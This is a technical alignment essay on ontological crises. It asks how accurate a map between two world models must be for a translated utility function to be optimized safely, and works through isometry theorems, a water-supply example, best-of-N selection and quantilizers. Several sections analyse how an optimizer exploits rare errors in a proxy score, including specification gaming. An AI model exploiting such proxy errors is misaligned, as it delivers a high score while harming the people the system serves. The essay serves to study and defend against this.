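# How precise a mapping between two models' concepts must be to transfer a utility function safely

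## Background: utility functions, world models and maps between them

Decision theorists describe an agent's goals with a utility function, which assigns a number to every state the agent might bring about, with higher numbers for better states. An agent that maximizes expected utility takes the action whose possible outcomes have the highest average utility, weighted by their probabilities. A utility function is defined on states as a particular model of the world describes them, so if engineers replace that model, the old function no longer applies. They can try to fix this by building a map that translates states of the new model into states of the old one, then applying the old function to the result. It is hard to say how accurate the map has to be, because an agent that maximizes the translated function will steer towards whatever states score highest, and those may be states on which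 nobody has checked the map.

### World models and latent variables

*World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a world model as an internal predictive model of how an environment changes over time and how those changes depend on an agent's actions. Given the current state and an action, the model yields probabilities for the next state, the next observation and the reward. Sensors rarely show everything, so the model usually has to infer the state from the history of observations and actions. A latent variable is a quantity that the model infers in this way instead of observing directly. For example, a system that runs a town's water supply might have sensors that report cloudiness, chlorine and pressure at a few points in the pipes. Whether the water in a given kitchen is safe to drink is a latent variable, because no sensor measures it directly.

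Programmers who write a world model by hand can label its variables and attach utilities to them. A trained neural network has no labels, so researchers have to find out what the numbers in its representations stand for. A representation is the long list of activations that the network's internal units produce for a given input. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives the example of a network that steers a robot vacuum cleaner from camera images. Under the paper's definition, the network contains a model of the room if some simple function, typically a linear one, can compute the robot's position on a floor plan from the activations. The function has to be simple because a complicated enough one could compute the position from almost any representation that kept the information, and we would then learn little about the network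 from its success.

Their other example is a network that earlier researchers had trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the reviewer was pleased, so someone could define a utility function that increases with that neuron's activation. If they then trained a second network on the same reviews from a different random start, the neuron in the same place would most likely track something else. The utility function could still be computed, but it would no longer measure whether reviewers were pleased.

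The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues in the essay *The Pointers Problem* that people value things they infer, such as trees and other people, rather than sense data. They want others to be happy, not merely to look happy. A utility function defined on raw sensor readings would not need translating when the model changes, because the readings stay the same, but it would rate a convincing fake as highly as the real thing. The function therefore has to take latent variables as its inputs, which belong to a model.

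### What breaks when the model changes

*Ontology identification problem*, an article by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in the online alignment encyclopedia Arbital, gives a standard illustration. Suppose that an agent's world model represents matter as classical atoms, each with a type code, and that carbon has the code 6. Its designers want diamonds, so they write a utility function that counts type-6 objects bound to exactly four other type-6 objects. Then the agent learns nuclear physics and moves to a model built from protons, neutrons and electrons. That model contains no type-6 objects, so the count is zero in every state. A physicist would immediately identify carbon atoms as those whose nuclei have six protons and keep counting, but Yudkowsky knew of no general formula for making such identifications.

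Forbidding the agent to change its model does not help much. An agent restricted to hypotheses about classical atoms would explain the results of quantum experiments by supposing that they came from a simulation of quantum physics, run on a gigantic computer made of classical atoms. It would then try to make diamonds in the imagined universe outside the computer.

Yudkowsky's example involves new physics, but he expects the problem to arise much earlier, as soon as an agent finds a more efficient way to represent the same diamonds. In neural networks, ordinary retraining may be enough to cause it. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) describes the same problem in terms of how the utility function is specified. A utility of 1 "when John Smith is healthy" assumes that the learned model contains something that corresponds to John Smith, and it may not.

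This situation is usually called an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things a model represents. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems of agents that are part of the world they reason about, takes the term from de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). A forum overview from August 2026, *The Open Problems of the AI Alignment Field and Their Cruxes*, still lists among its open questions whether a goal survives when the world model is rebuilt.

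### De Blanc's method

De Blanc was the first to state the problem formally, and proposed a tentative solution. The paper deals with models that have a finite number of hidden states. At each step, a model receives an action, moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the action and the previous state, and emits an observation with a probability that depends on the new state. The agent has an old model, on which its utility function U is defined, and a new model that it now considers more accurate. Both models use the same actions and observations.

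The proposal is to construct a map T from new states to old ones and to use U(T(y)) as the utility of a new state y. The map may be probabilistic, sending one new state partly to one old state and partly to another, in which case the utility of y is the average of U over the old states it might land on. To find T, de Blanc also introduces a map R in the opposite direction and fits the two together so that each model can stand in for the other. Write P₀ and P₁ for the tables of transition probabilities in the old and new models under a given action, and A₀ and A₁ for the tables that give the probability of each observation in each state. Then the fit should make

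- R P₀ T close to P₁, and T P₁ R close to P₀, for every action;
- A₀ T close to A₁, and A₁ R close to A₀.

If we translate a state of the new model into the old one, use the old model to predict what an action will do, and translate the prediction back, the result should agree with what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction. Translated states should also lead to the same expectations about what the sensors will show. De Blanc measures closeness by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, summed over all states and actions. The method doesn't use the labels of the states, so the match depends only on the models' structure.

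The worked example is a corridor with four positions in the old model and five in the new one. The agent can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. In the old model, it gets utility 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere. De Blanc ran a simple hill-climbing search for a mapping between the models ten times from random starting points, and it stopped at several different local optima. The best solution maps the ends of the new corridor to the matching ends of the old one, the new second position to the old second, and the new fourth to the old third. It splits the new middle position almost evenly, with probability 0.503 on the old second position and 0.496 on the old third. The translated utility is 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere, as most people would want.

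De Blanc remarks that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the original state, but this is generous for the middle position. From there, the round trip returns to the middle with a probability of only 0.276 and is more likely to end at either neighbour. The imprecision does no harm here because U is zero on all the positions involved. If the agent had instead wanted to stand in the second position from the left, the same map would give the middle of the new corridor a utility of about one half, and it is not clear that anything in either model could settle whether that value is right. So even in a world of five states, one cannot judge whether a map is good enough without knowing which utility function it has to transfer. De Blanc's criterion ignores U and weights every state equally.

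De Blanc calls the method "of an ad-hoc character" and notes that it covers only this class of models and is computationally intractable for large ones. The paper also leaves open how to handle continuous models or changes in the agent's sensors.

### Why maps between neural networks seemed possible

The easiest way to connect two neural networks is with paired examples, by running the same inputs through both and fitting a map from one set of activations to the other. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argued that separately trained networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever their objectives and training data, even when one learns from images and another from text. On this account, the networks increasingly agree on which inputs are similar, though their coordinates may differ entirely. One reason they give is that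 fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve a few. If two networks do arrange the same concepts in the same pattern, one might line up the patterns without any paired examples, much as one can match two unlabelled charts of the same coast. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, developed this idea into a stronger hypothesis and trained a translator for text representations on unpaired data. However, the representations that Huh and colleagues found were similar but not identical, and their mathematical argument holds strictly only where each observation fully determines the underlying event. Later work such as *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) examines how to measure the convergence, and *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) extends the question to models that predict the results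 of actions.

### Errors in a map and errors in value

A few definitions let us compare results from these different literatures. Let U be a utility function that assigns each state of the old model a number between 0 and 1. A *translation map* T takes each state y of the new model to a state T(y) of the old one. For neural networks, these "states" are usually representations. The *ideal map* T* takes each y to the old state with the same meaning. The agent maximizes the *translated utility* U(T(y)), but its designers wanted it to maximize the *intended utility* U(T*(y)). The *value error* at y is the translated utility minus the intended utility, so it is positive when the translation overrates the state.

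Nobody can inspect every state, so researchers fit and test a map on a sample. The distribution the sample comes from is the *reference distribution*. The *average error* is the mean size of the error over that distribution. The *worst-case error* is the largest size of the error on any state, however rare.

Both notions apply to value errors and to errors in the map itself, meaning the distance between T(y) and T*(y). Jha and colleagues report three measures of map error, each averaged over test texts: how closely a translated vector's direction matches that of the correct vector, how often the correct vector is its nearest neighbour, and how far down the list of neighbours the correct vector comes. These measures have the advantage that one can find the correct vector independently by running the second network on the same text.

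An *isometry* is a map that preserves all distances exactly, and a *near-isometry* preserves them up to a small error ε:

|d(T(y), T(y′)) − d(y, y′)| ≤ ε for every pair of states y and y′.

This condition does not involve U or T*, so researchers can test it on any sample of pairs without knowing what any of the states mean.

*Regret* is the intended utility lost by optimizing the translated utility instead. If ŷ is the reachable state with the highest translated utility, and y° the one with the highest intended utility, the regret is U(T*(y°)) − U(T*(ŷ)). A large value error on a state that the agent never selects may add no regret. An error that raises the score of every state by the same amount also adds none, because it doesn't change their order.

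All this assumes that an ideal map exists, which is a simplification. Wentworth gives the example of a person who values the happiness of ghosts, which won't correspond to any state in a better model of the world. Other cases are borderline, such as whether the diamond-maximizer should count carbon-14, with its two extra neutrons, as carbon. Yudkowsky points out that this decision is itself a value judgement, like deciding how far a chimpanzee counts as a person.

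Researchers disagree about whether human concepts generally have faithful counterparts inside an AI system. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth attributes to Yudkowsky the view that they mostly do not, at least in the places that matter, and puts perhaps 10 to 20 percent weight on it himself. In the less extreme version of this view, a faithful translation exists but is very long, and instilling it would take "very high precision". *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) states conditions that guarantee one model's latent variables can be translated into another's. Where no ideal map exists, the value error is undefined, and it is meaningless to ask how small it must be until someone decides what the old values should mean in the new model.

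### A water supply

The town's water system can serve as a test case. Its utility function, defined on the old world model, runs from 0 for a supply that would poison people to 1 for a perfectly clean one. Ordinary supplies contain trace impurities and score somewhat below 1. Engineers then replace the world model and fit a translation map. The reference distribution consists of the states that the supply passes through in normal operation. The map agrees with the ideal map on all of these states except one, which has a probability of one in a million. In that state the supply is contaminated and its intended utility is 0, but the map translates it into the cleanest supply that the old model can describe, with a utility of 1. The system could produce this state with an unusual combination of treatment settings.

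## What a nearly distance-preserving map guarantees about values

In the water-supply example, a single mistranslated state makes the map unsafe. If the translated utility is instead wrong by at most a small number η in every state, it is safe to optimize, and the proof is short.

As before, ŷ is the state that the agent chooses and y° the one its designers would have chosen.

- U(T*(ŷ)) ≥ U(T(ŷ)) − η, since the translation overrates ŷ by at most η.
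- U(T(ŷ)) ≥ U(T(y°)), since the agent chose ŷ for its translated utility.
- U(T(y°)) ≥ U(T*(y°)) − η, since the translation underrates y° by at most η.

Chaining these inequalities gives U(T*(ŷ)) ≥ U(T*(y°)) − 2η, so the regret is at most 2η. No smaller bound holds in general. For example, if two supplies have intended utilities of 0.9 and 0.7, and the map underrates the better one by 0.1 and overrates the worse one by 0.1, both score 0.8. An agent that breaks the tie by choosing the worse one loses 0.2, which is 2η for η = 0.1.

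The bound holds no matter how many states the agent searches. It also covers actions with uncertain outcomes, because an average of errors no larger than η is no larger than η. If the agent chooses a state whose score is within τ of the highest, it loses at most 2η + τ.

The proof uses only the errors at ŷ and y°. Underrating y° makes the agent miss an opportunity, whereas overrating ŷ can lead it into a disaster that it had scored as a success. If the map never overrates a state, the agent always gets at least the utility it expected, even if the map badly underrates most good states.

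### From map error to value error

The value error caused by a map error depends on how steep the utility function is. Suppose U changes by at most L per unit of distance, and T(y) is never more than δ away from T*(y). Then the value error is at most Lδ everywhere, and by the argument above the regret is at most 2Lδ.

For example, with L = 5, moving a distance of 0.2 may be enough to turn a perfectly clean supply into a poisonous one. If a map is off by at most 0.01, its value errors are at most 0.05 and the utility lost is at most 0.1. Distances between representations have no natural unit, and doubling them all would halve L, so a map error of 0.01 can be judged only when L is known in the same units.

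Some utility functions have no finite L. If a supply is worth 1 when a contaminant is below the legal limit and 0 when it is above, two supplies on either side of the limit can be arbitrarily close together and still differ in value by 1. Any displacement, however small, can then switch the value of some state between 0 and 1. Such functions are common. According to *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, the true measure of success in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, may be 1 for success and 0 otherwise. Designers often replace this measure with a reward that gives more frequent feedback, because the original is hard to learn from.

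Treatment costs money, so an agent that also has to save money will treat the water only as much as the limit requires. Although few states may lie close to the limit, the state it prefers will be right at it, where even a tiny error in the map can determine whether the supply is legal.

Engineers who know δ can add a safety margin by counting a supply as safe only if its translation lies more than δ inside the limit. The correct translation is at most δ away from that point, so it is inside the limit too. With this margin, they will reject some safe supplies that come within 2δ of the limit. The margin has to use the worst-case δ, because one based on the average error would not cover some states.

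### What distances leave open

Nobody can measure δ on every state. Testing whether a map preserves distances is easier, but a map can preserve them exactly and still reverse the utility function.

Suppose the states of the water supply lie on a line from −1 (contaminated) to +1 (clean), symmetrically about 0, and let U(x) = (1 + x)/2. Suppose also that both models use the same coordinates, so the ideal map is T*(y) = y. The reflection T(y) = −y preserves every distance, since |(−y) − (−y′)| = |y − y′|, so it is an exact isometry (ε = 0). The translated utility is then (1 − y)/2. An agent that maximizes it drives the supply to −1, expecting a utility of 1 but getting 0, which is the largest possible regret.

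The same ambiguity arises in real training. Embeddings are vectors that stand for texts, images or users. In *When Embedding Models Meet*, Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) point out that the objectives used to train them usually depend only on distances or dot products. (A dot product measures how closely two vectors point the same way, scaled by their lengths.) Rotating or reflecting the whole space leaves these objectives unchanged, so training does not favour one orientation over its mirror image. When the researchers trained versions of a film recommender on successive six-month windows of ratings, vectors from the later versions were useless for finding similar films among the first version's vectors until the researchers aligned them.

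Enough paired examples can settle the orientation. If some labelled points have the same pairwise distances in both models, a rigid motion (a combination of shifts, rotations and reflections) carries one set onto the other. By a theorem in *On Smooth Whitney Extensions of almost isometries with small distortion* (2014), this motion can always be chosen without a reflection if there are no more points than dimensions. A motion with a reflection works equally well, because n points in n dimensions always lie in some hyperplane (a flat slice with one dimension fewer), and reflecting the space across it leaves them where they are. Fixing the orientation therefore takes n + 1 points that do not share a hyperplane. Without labels the problem is harder still, because one often doesn't know "which point to map to which" (*On the Whitney Extension-Interpolation-Alignment problem for almost isometries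 with small distortion*, 2014).

In practice, a thousand pairs may do little better than n if they nearly share a hyperplane. Suppose contamination is one of many coordinates, and normal operation keeps it within 0.001 of its usual value. Reflecting that coordinate about the usual value moves every normal state by at most 0.002, which would easily pass for noise in a fitted map. But the reflection also moves a supply with contamination one unit above the usual value to one unit below it, which represents exceptional purity in the old model.

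### The Hyers–Ulam theorem

One might still hope that a map which nearly preserves distances is at least close to some exact isometry, so that the only remaining task is to find the right one. Hyers and Ulam (1945), in *On approximate isometries*, proved that this is so under certain conditions. Their setting is a Hilbert space, which generalizes ordinary Euclidean space to any number of dimensions, including infinitely many. Let f map such a space onto itself, so that every point is the image of some point. Let f also keep the origin fixed and change no distance by more than ε. Then there is an exact linear isometry Q such that

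‖f(x) − Q(x)‖ ≤ 10ε for every x.

The function f need not be linear or even continuous. Q(x) is defined as the limit of f(2ᵏx)/2ᵏ as k grows. Since f changes every distance by at most ε, however large the distance, dividing by 2ᵏ reduces the distortion to at most ε/2ᵏ, which tends to zero. The rest of the proof shows that f stays close to Q everywhere.

In *A survey of nearisometries*, Väisälä (2001) recounts how later mathematicians improved the constant. Gevirtz reduced it to 5ε in 1983, with a proof that also covers spaces with more general notions of length, and Omladič and Šemrl reached 2ε in 1995. An example by Dilworth shows that 2ε is the best possible. Define f on the line by f(x) = x − ε, except that f(0) = 0 and f(ε) = −ε. This map changes no distance by more than ε, but it differs from the identity by 2ε at the point ε. The only other linear isometry of the line is the reflection,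 which is infinitely far from f.

Requiring f to keep the origin fixed is harmless, because one can always shift f by a constant. The requirement that f reach every point matters more. One can drop it when both spaces have the same finite number of dimensions, but a new model often has a different number from the old one. When the new model has fewer, f can stray far from any straight line. For example, the function f(x) = (x, √(2ε|x|)) sends a line into a plane and changes no distance by more than ε, but it drifts away from every straight line without limit. With ε = 0.01, the point at x = 100 has moved sideways by about 1.4. Distances change so little because sideways movement adds very little to the length of a long line.

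Šemrl (2025), in *Approximate isometries of Hilbert spaces*, bounded the drift. There is always a linear isometry Q from the smaller space into the larger one such that f(x) differs from Q(x) by at most 2ε along the image of Q and by at most √(6ε‖x‖ + ε²) perpendicular to it. Šemrl showed that the constant 6 can't be replaced by anything below 2, but could not determine whether 6 is the best possible.

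If the new model has more dimensions than the old, no map can meet the condition over the whole space. By Šemrl's theorem, if a near-isometry existed, there would also be an exact linear isometry from the larger space into the smaller, which is impossible. Any translation from the new model to the old must therefore merge some states that are far apart in the new model.

### Bounded sets

A more basic limitation is that the theorem derives Q from the behaviour of f infinitely far from the origin. Väisälä remarks that it is therefore a property of maps at infinity and not really a global result. A neural network's representations occupy a bounded region, where no such limit is available and the known guarantees are weaker.

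Fickett proved a bound for maps on bounded sets in the early 1980s. As stated in *Hyers-Ulam stability of isometries on bounded domains* (Jung, 2021), a map that changes no distance in a bounded set by more than ε lies within 27ε^(1/2ⁿ) of an exact isometry, where n ≥ 2 is the number of dimensions. Choi and Jung (2023) object in *Hyers-Ulam stability of isometries on bounded domains-II* that this bound shrinks far too slowly as ε goes to zero. In ten dimensions, even when ε is a millionth of the set's diameter, the bound is more than 26 times the diameter, which is too large to constrain the map.

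Later results give much tighter bounds when the set is a ball of radius 1. Väisälä gives a bound of 10n^(3/2)ε. *The Stability of Isometry by Singular Value Decomposition* (Jung and Roh, 2025) lists improvements to 27nε by Vestfrid and, for small ε and at least four dimensions, to (16n + 8√n)ε by Choi and Jung. For embeddings with 768 dimensions, a common size, the last bound is about 12,500ε. It guarantees that a map is within 0.1 of an isometry only if the map preserves every distance to within 0.000008.

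These are upper limits, and typical maps may be much closer to exact isometries. But any such limit must grow somewhat with dimension. Matoušková showed that for any ε, however small, there is a number of dimensions in which some ε-near-isometry of the unit ball lies at least 0.7 from every exact isometry. The construction splits the space into planes and twists each of them into a spiral. For a map that stretches or shrinks distances by at most 10 percent, it needs more than 10¹⁴ dimensions, so it doesn't settle what can go wrong in a space of a few thousand.

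The bound also depends on the shape of the set. Väisälä defines a set's thickness as the width of the narrowest slab that contains it. For sets without isolated points, the distance to the nearest isometry is at most a constant times ε only if the thickness is a reasonable fraction of the diameter, and the constant grows as the set gets flatter. For completely flat sets, the general bound is proportional to √ε. For example, the map f(x) = (x, |x|√ε) bends the segment from −1 to 1 into a shallow V. With ε = 0.0001, this map is at least 0.005 from every isometry, or fifty times ε.

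For linear maps, which researchers often use to translate between networks, the bound on the distance to an exact isometry need not grow with the dimension n. Jung and Roh's bound on the unit ball is 8√n ε, but a direct argument gives ε. The singular value decomposition writes any square matrix as an isometry, then a stretch along perpendicular axes, then another isometry. If the map changes no distance in the ball by more than ε, every stretch factor lies between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Setting them all to 1 gives an exact isometry that differs from the original map by at most ε at every point in the ball.

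### Being near the wrong isometry

If Q is an exact isometry close to the translation map T, the triangle inequality splits the map error in two:

d(T(y), T*(y)) ≤ d(T(y), Q(y)) + d(Q(y), T*(y)).

The distance from T to Q depends on how much the map bends and stretches the space, and the theorems bound it by cε for some constant c. The distance from Q to T* depends on whether Q is the right isometry, which can't be determined from ε. If ρ is the largest value of this second distance over all states, the regret is at most 2L(cε + ρ). In the reflection example, ε is zero and ρ is 2, the full length of the line.

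Smaller orientation errors also matter. A rotation by an angle θ moves a state at distance r from the axis by 2r sin(θ/2). A one-degree error therefore moves a state at distance 1 by about 0.017, so with L = 5 the guarantee allows a loss of up to 0.17.

The ideal map need not be an isometry, because the new model may spread out some states that the old one bunched together. If the correct translations of two states are further apart than the states themselves by s, a map that preserves distances to within ε must misplace at least one of the two by (s − ε)/2 or more. In that case, a map that preserves distances better can be a worse translation. Later sections take up the empirical question of how closely real networks agree on distances.

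### When distances hold only on average

The theorems require that no distance changes by more than ε. Researchers can check only a sample of pairs and usually report the average change. A small average is a much weaker condition, because a single state appears in very few of the pairs and so has little effect on the average.

Suppose that T agrees with an exact isometry except at one state, which has probability p and which T places a distance Δ from where the isometry would. Only pairs that include this state are distorted. They make up less than a fraction 2p of all pairs, and none is distorted by more than Δ, so the average distortion is below 2pΔ. For the one-in-a-million state in the water supply, that is two millionths of Δ, and a test on 10,000 random pairs would have about a 2 percent chance of including the state. If the distance condition held for every pair, Δ could not be much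 larger than ε, but a bound on the average barely limits Δ when p is small.

Maystre and colleagues prove the corresponding theorem for averages. They align two sets of paired vectors by orthogonal Procrustes, which finds the rotation or reflection that minimizes the total squared distance between partners. If δ² is the mean squared difference between the two models' dot products, the mean squared distance between partners after alignment is at most √(2D)·δ, where D is the number of dimensions. An earlier bound, in *Perturbation Bounds for Procrustes, Classical Scaling, and Trilateration* (2018), depends on the pseudo-inverse of the configuration of points, which becomes large when the points nearly lie in a hyperplane. Maystre and colleagues' bound does not depend on the data, and they give an example in which it is exact.

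The bound on the mean squared distance is still loose in high dimensions. With D = 768 and dot products that are typically off by 0.01, the mean squared distance could be as high as 0.39. That is a typical displacement of about 0.63 between vectors of length 1, which can be at most 2 apart. Maystre and colleagues consider the guarantees for bounded sets impractical, and bounding the average makes sense for retrieving documents or films, where a few bad matches do little harm. But it gives no useful limit for any particular vector. If 10,000 pairs have a mean squared distance of 0.01, their squared distances add up to 100, so one pair could still be 2 apart, since that would contribute only 4 to the total.

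### Whether smoothness helps

An average can obscure a single bad state because the value error can be very large at that state and zero right beside it. If value errors could change only gradually between nearby states, a large error at one state would mean smaller errors around it, and these should show up in the average.

Suppose that the value error changes by at most Λ per unit of distance, and that it has size h at some state. At a distance s from that state, it is still at least h − Λs, so it stays above zero out to a radius of h/Λ. The smallest error compatible with this has the shape of a cone with height h. Now take a region with n dimensions and volume 1, and let the reference distribution be uniform over it. The base of the cone has volume V_n(h/Λ)ⁿ, where V_n is the volume of the unit ball, and the average height of a cone is h/(n + 1). If the cone fits inside the region, it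 adds at least

V_n (h/Λ)ⁿ · h/(n + 1)

to the average error. An average below this amount rules out an error of size h, at least away from the edges of the region. The following table gives the values for Λ = 10 and h = 1, the largest error possible.

| Dimensions | Share of the region under the cone | Average error needed to rule the cone out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | below 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.031 | below 0.0105 |
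| 3 | 0.0042 | below 0.00105 |
| 5 | 5.3 × 10⁻⁵ | below 8.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10 | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | below 2.3 × 10⁻¹¹ |

On a line, if the error is smooth, an average error of a few percent is enough to exclude a catastrophe. In ten dimensions, no realistic test could establish the required average. A tester who drew states at random would need about four billion of them to expect one under the cone. If the worst state is at a corner of a cubical region, only 1/1,024 of the cone lies inside the region, and the required average falls to about 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁴. In n dimensions, halving the largest error that an average permits requires dividing the average by 2ⁿ⁺¹, which is 4 on a line and 2,048 in ten dimensions.

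The relevant n is the number of directions in which states actually vary, which may be much smaller than the number of activations. This helps, but only if the optimizer stays within those directions. Assuming a uniform distribution is also optimistic, because where reference states are a thousand times sparser than average, the cone contributes a thousand times less.

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* reaches a similar conclusion about learned reward functions. It proves that a sufficiently low expected error guarantees low regret even in the worst case, but that no fixed level of error is low enough for every data distribution. When there are finitely many states, this is because the error at a state of probability p is at most the average error divided by p. A small enough average therefore limits the error at every state with nonzero probability, but how small it must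 be depends on the rarest such state. The water-supply map has an average value error of exactly one in a million, all of it from the state that matters.

Linearity helps far more than smoothness. If T and T* are both linear, apart from a constant shift, their difference is too, so it cannot form a cone. When the reference states are uniform over a cube, the largest map error anywhere in the cube is at most √(1 + 3n) times the root-mean-square error, or about 5.6 times in ten dimensions. For other distributions, the bound depends on how unusual the state is. If a state differs from the mean by k standard deviations in one direction, and that direction is uncorrelated with the rest, the map error there is at most √(1 + k²) times the root-mean-square error. Suppose contamination normally varies with a standard deviation of 0.001. A supply with contamination one unit above the mean is then 1,000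 standard deviations out, and a linear map with a root-mean-square error of 0.001 could misplace it by a full unit.

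## How selection multiplies a small average error

The water-supply map misreads one state, which comes up once in a million times in normal operation. An optimizer produces that state more often because no other state scores higher. The harm depends on the factor by which the optimizer raises the state's frequency, and one can limit this factor without knowing where the map's errors are.

### The density-ratio inequality

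Write μ(y) for the probability of state y under the reference distribution, π(y) for its probability under the optimizer, and |e(y)| for the size of the value error there. The density ratio at y is π(y)/μ(y). If K is the largest density ratio over all states, then

Σ π(y)|e(y)| = Σ [π(y)/μ(y)] μ(y)|e(y)| ≤ K Σ μ(y)|e(y)|.

The left side is the average error under the optimizer, and the sum on the right is the average error that a tester would measure. So selection can multiply the measured error by at most K. It multiplies the error by exactly K when all the error is in the states whose probability the optimizer raises by the largest factor. If the optimizer ever picks a state that has zero probability under the reference distribution, K is infinite and the inequality gives no finite bound.

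Regret is the optimizer's shortfall in intended utility relative to a comparator, which is some other way of choosing states, such as sampling from the supplies that are truly the best. It is the sum of three terms: how far the translation underrates the comparator's states, how much higher the comparator scores on the translated utility, and how far the translation overrates the optimizer's states. The inequality limits the first and third terms, each with its own K. Harder selection lowers the second term, because the optimizer finds higher scores, but raises the limit on the third.

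Everything in this section applies to any score that stands in for a true value. Most of the results below come from work on language models, where the score is a trained prediction of how good a response is. They also apply to a translated utility, because it is a score that stands in for the intended utility.

### Best-of-N on the water supply

The simplest optimizer to analyse is best-of-N selection, which draws N candidates independently from the reference distribution and takes the one with the highest score. It can only choose a state it has drawn, and the chance of drawing a state of probability p at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is at most Np. The density ratio between the selected distribution and the reference distribution is therefore at most N. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, use the expression 1 − (1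 − p)^N to bound how far best-of-N can depart from the distribution it samples.

The misread supply has p = 10⁻⁶ and a translated utility of 1. Suppose the map is right about all other supplies and their utilities are spread evenly between 0.8 and 0.9. The misread supply is then selected whenever it appears.

| Candidates (N) | Chance of picking the misread state | Expected translated utility | Expected intended utility |
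|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.850 | 0.850 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.900 | 0.899 |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 0.901 | 0.891 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.910 | 0.814 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 0.963 | 0.331 |
| 10,000,000 | over 99.99% | 1.000 | 0.00004 |

The first thousand candidates bring nearly all the benefit of selection. After that, real quality falls while the translated utility keeps rising, so an operator who watches only the score will see steady improvement. The best N is about 333, and it would be about 3,333 if the misread state were a hundred times rarer. The right amount of selection depends on how often the map is wrong, which the operator cannot learn from the scores.

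When Np is small, the chance of disaster is almost exactly Np, so no general bound can be much tighter than this inequality. Without further assumptions about the errors, keeping the expected error under 0.01 requires an average error under 0.01/N. That is one in 100,000 for a thousand candidates and one in 100 million for a million.

Testing to that standard takes a lot of work. Suppose that every error is either 0 or 1, and that a tester checks m random states and finds no errors. The tester can then claim, with 95 percent confidence, that the error rate is below about 3/m. Lowering this bound to 0.01/N requires m = 300N, which is 300 times as many states as the optimizer will consider. For each state, the tester must work out the correct translation, whereas the optimizer only has to compute a score.

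The factor N applies only at the very top of the ranking. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) uses the exact density ratio, which is N·F^(N−1) when no two states tie. Here F is the share of reference states that score no higher than the one in question. With N = 1,000, the highest-scoring states become 1,000 times more likely and those at the edge of the top 0.1 percent about 370 times more likely, but a state at the 99th percentile becomes 23 times less likely. The map can therefore be quite imprecise about states that score well but not near the top, but it needs to be precise about the highest-scoring states, because overrating a state pushes it toward the top.

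The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference distribution, a common measure of selection pressure, largely does not reflect this. For best-of-N, the divergence is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, a bound that Mroueh (2024) extends to other divergences in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*. Going from a thousand candidates to a million roughly doubles the bound, from 5.9 to 12.8, but raises the chance of poisoning the town more than 600-fold.

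### Quantilizers

One can also limit the density ratio directly instead of limiting the number of candidates. In a paper for a 2016 workshop, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed an agent called a quantilizer, which ranks the possible actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q of the reference distribution. In the water example, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would pick a supply from the top 1 percent, in proportion to how often each occurs in normal operation.

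A q-quantilizer chooses from a set that has probability q under the reference distribution, so no state becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement of Taylor's work, applies this bound to any harm that the utility function leaves out. On average, a 0.1-quantilizer causes at most 10 times as much of that harm as sampling from the reference distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer causes at most 100 times as much. With the water-supply map, the 0.01-quantilizer picks the misread state once in 10,000 choices, however many supplies it ranks. Keeping its expected error under 0.01 requires an average error under 0.01q, or 0.0001.

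Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same limit on the density ratio achieves a higher expected score. If no state y may have probability above μ(y)/q, the expected score is highest when the highest-scoring states each get that much until the probability runs out, which is what a quantilizer does. Best-of-100 has the same limit as a 0.01-quantilizer but does not make full use of it, so its choice lies on average about 1 percent from the top of the ranking, compared with half a percent for the quantilizer.

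Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examined when this guarantee is the best available. Let k be the average hidden loss (loss the score doesn't measure) under the reference distribution. A quantilizer's true performance is at least its expected score minus k/q, provided that hidden effects are never gains. If instead no hidden loss can exceed some small amount c, full optimization achieves at least the highest score minus c. This is the worst-case guarantee again, and it may be better than any guarantee available for a quantilizer.

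Carey proves that only imitating the reference distribution exactly has any guarantee when hidden gains and losses can both be unlimited and k measures only their balance. Suppose that some habits of the plant's operators do great unnoticed good and others do equal unnoticed harm. Then k is zero, but a quantilizer may keep the harmful habits and drop the good ones. The average error of a translation map avoids this problem because the sizes of errors can't cancel.

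Carey points out in the essay *When to use quantilization* that an agent maximizing the score minus a penalty for unusual states still tends to settle on one fixed action, which could carry an unlimited hidden loss. Always choosing a single state gives a density ratio of one over that state's reference probability, which is infinite if the states form a continuum. A quantilizer keeps the ratio down by randomizing its choice.

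### Squared error and coverage

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, give the fullest analysis of best-of-N with an imperfect score. A language model produces responses to a prompt, a second network, the reward model, scores them, and the true reward is unknown. For a translation map, the language model's distribution corresponds to the reference distribution, the reward model to the translated utility, and the true reward to the intended utility. They measure the score's accuracy by its mean squared error, ε², under the reference distribution. The water-supply map's only error has size 1 and probability 10⁻⁶ under that distribution, so ε² = 10⁻⁶ and ε = 0.001.

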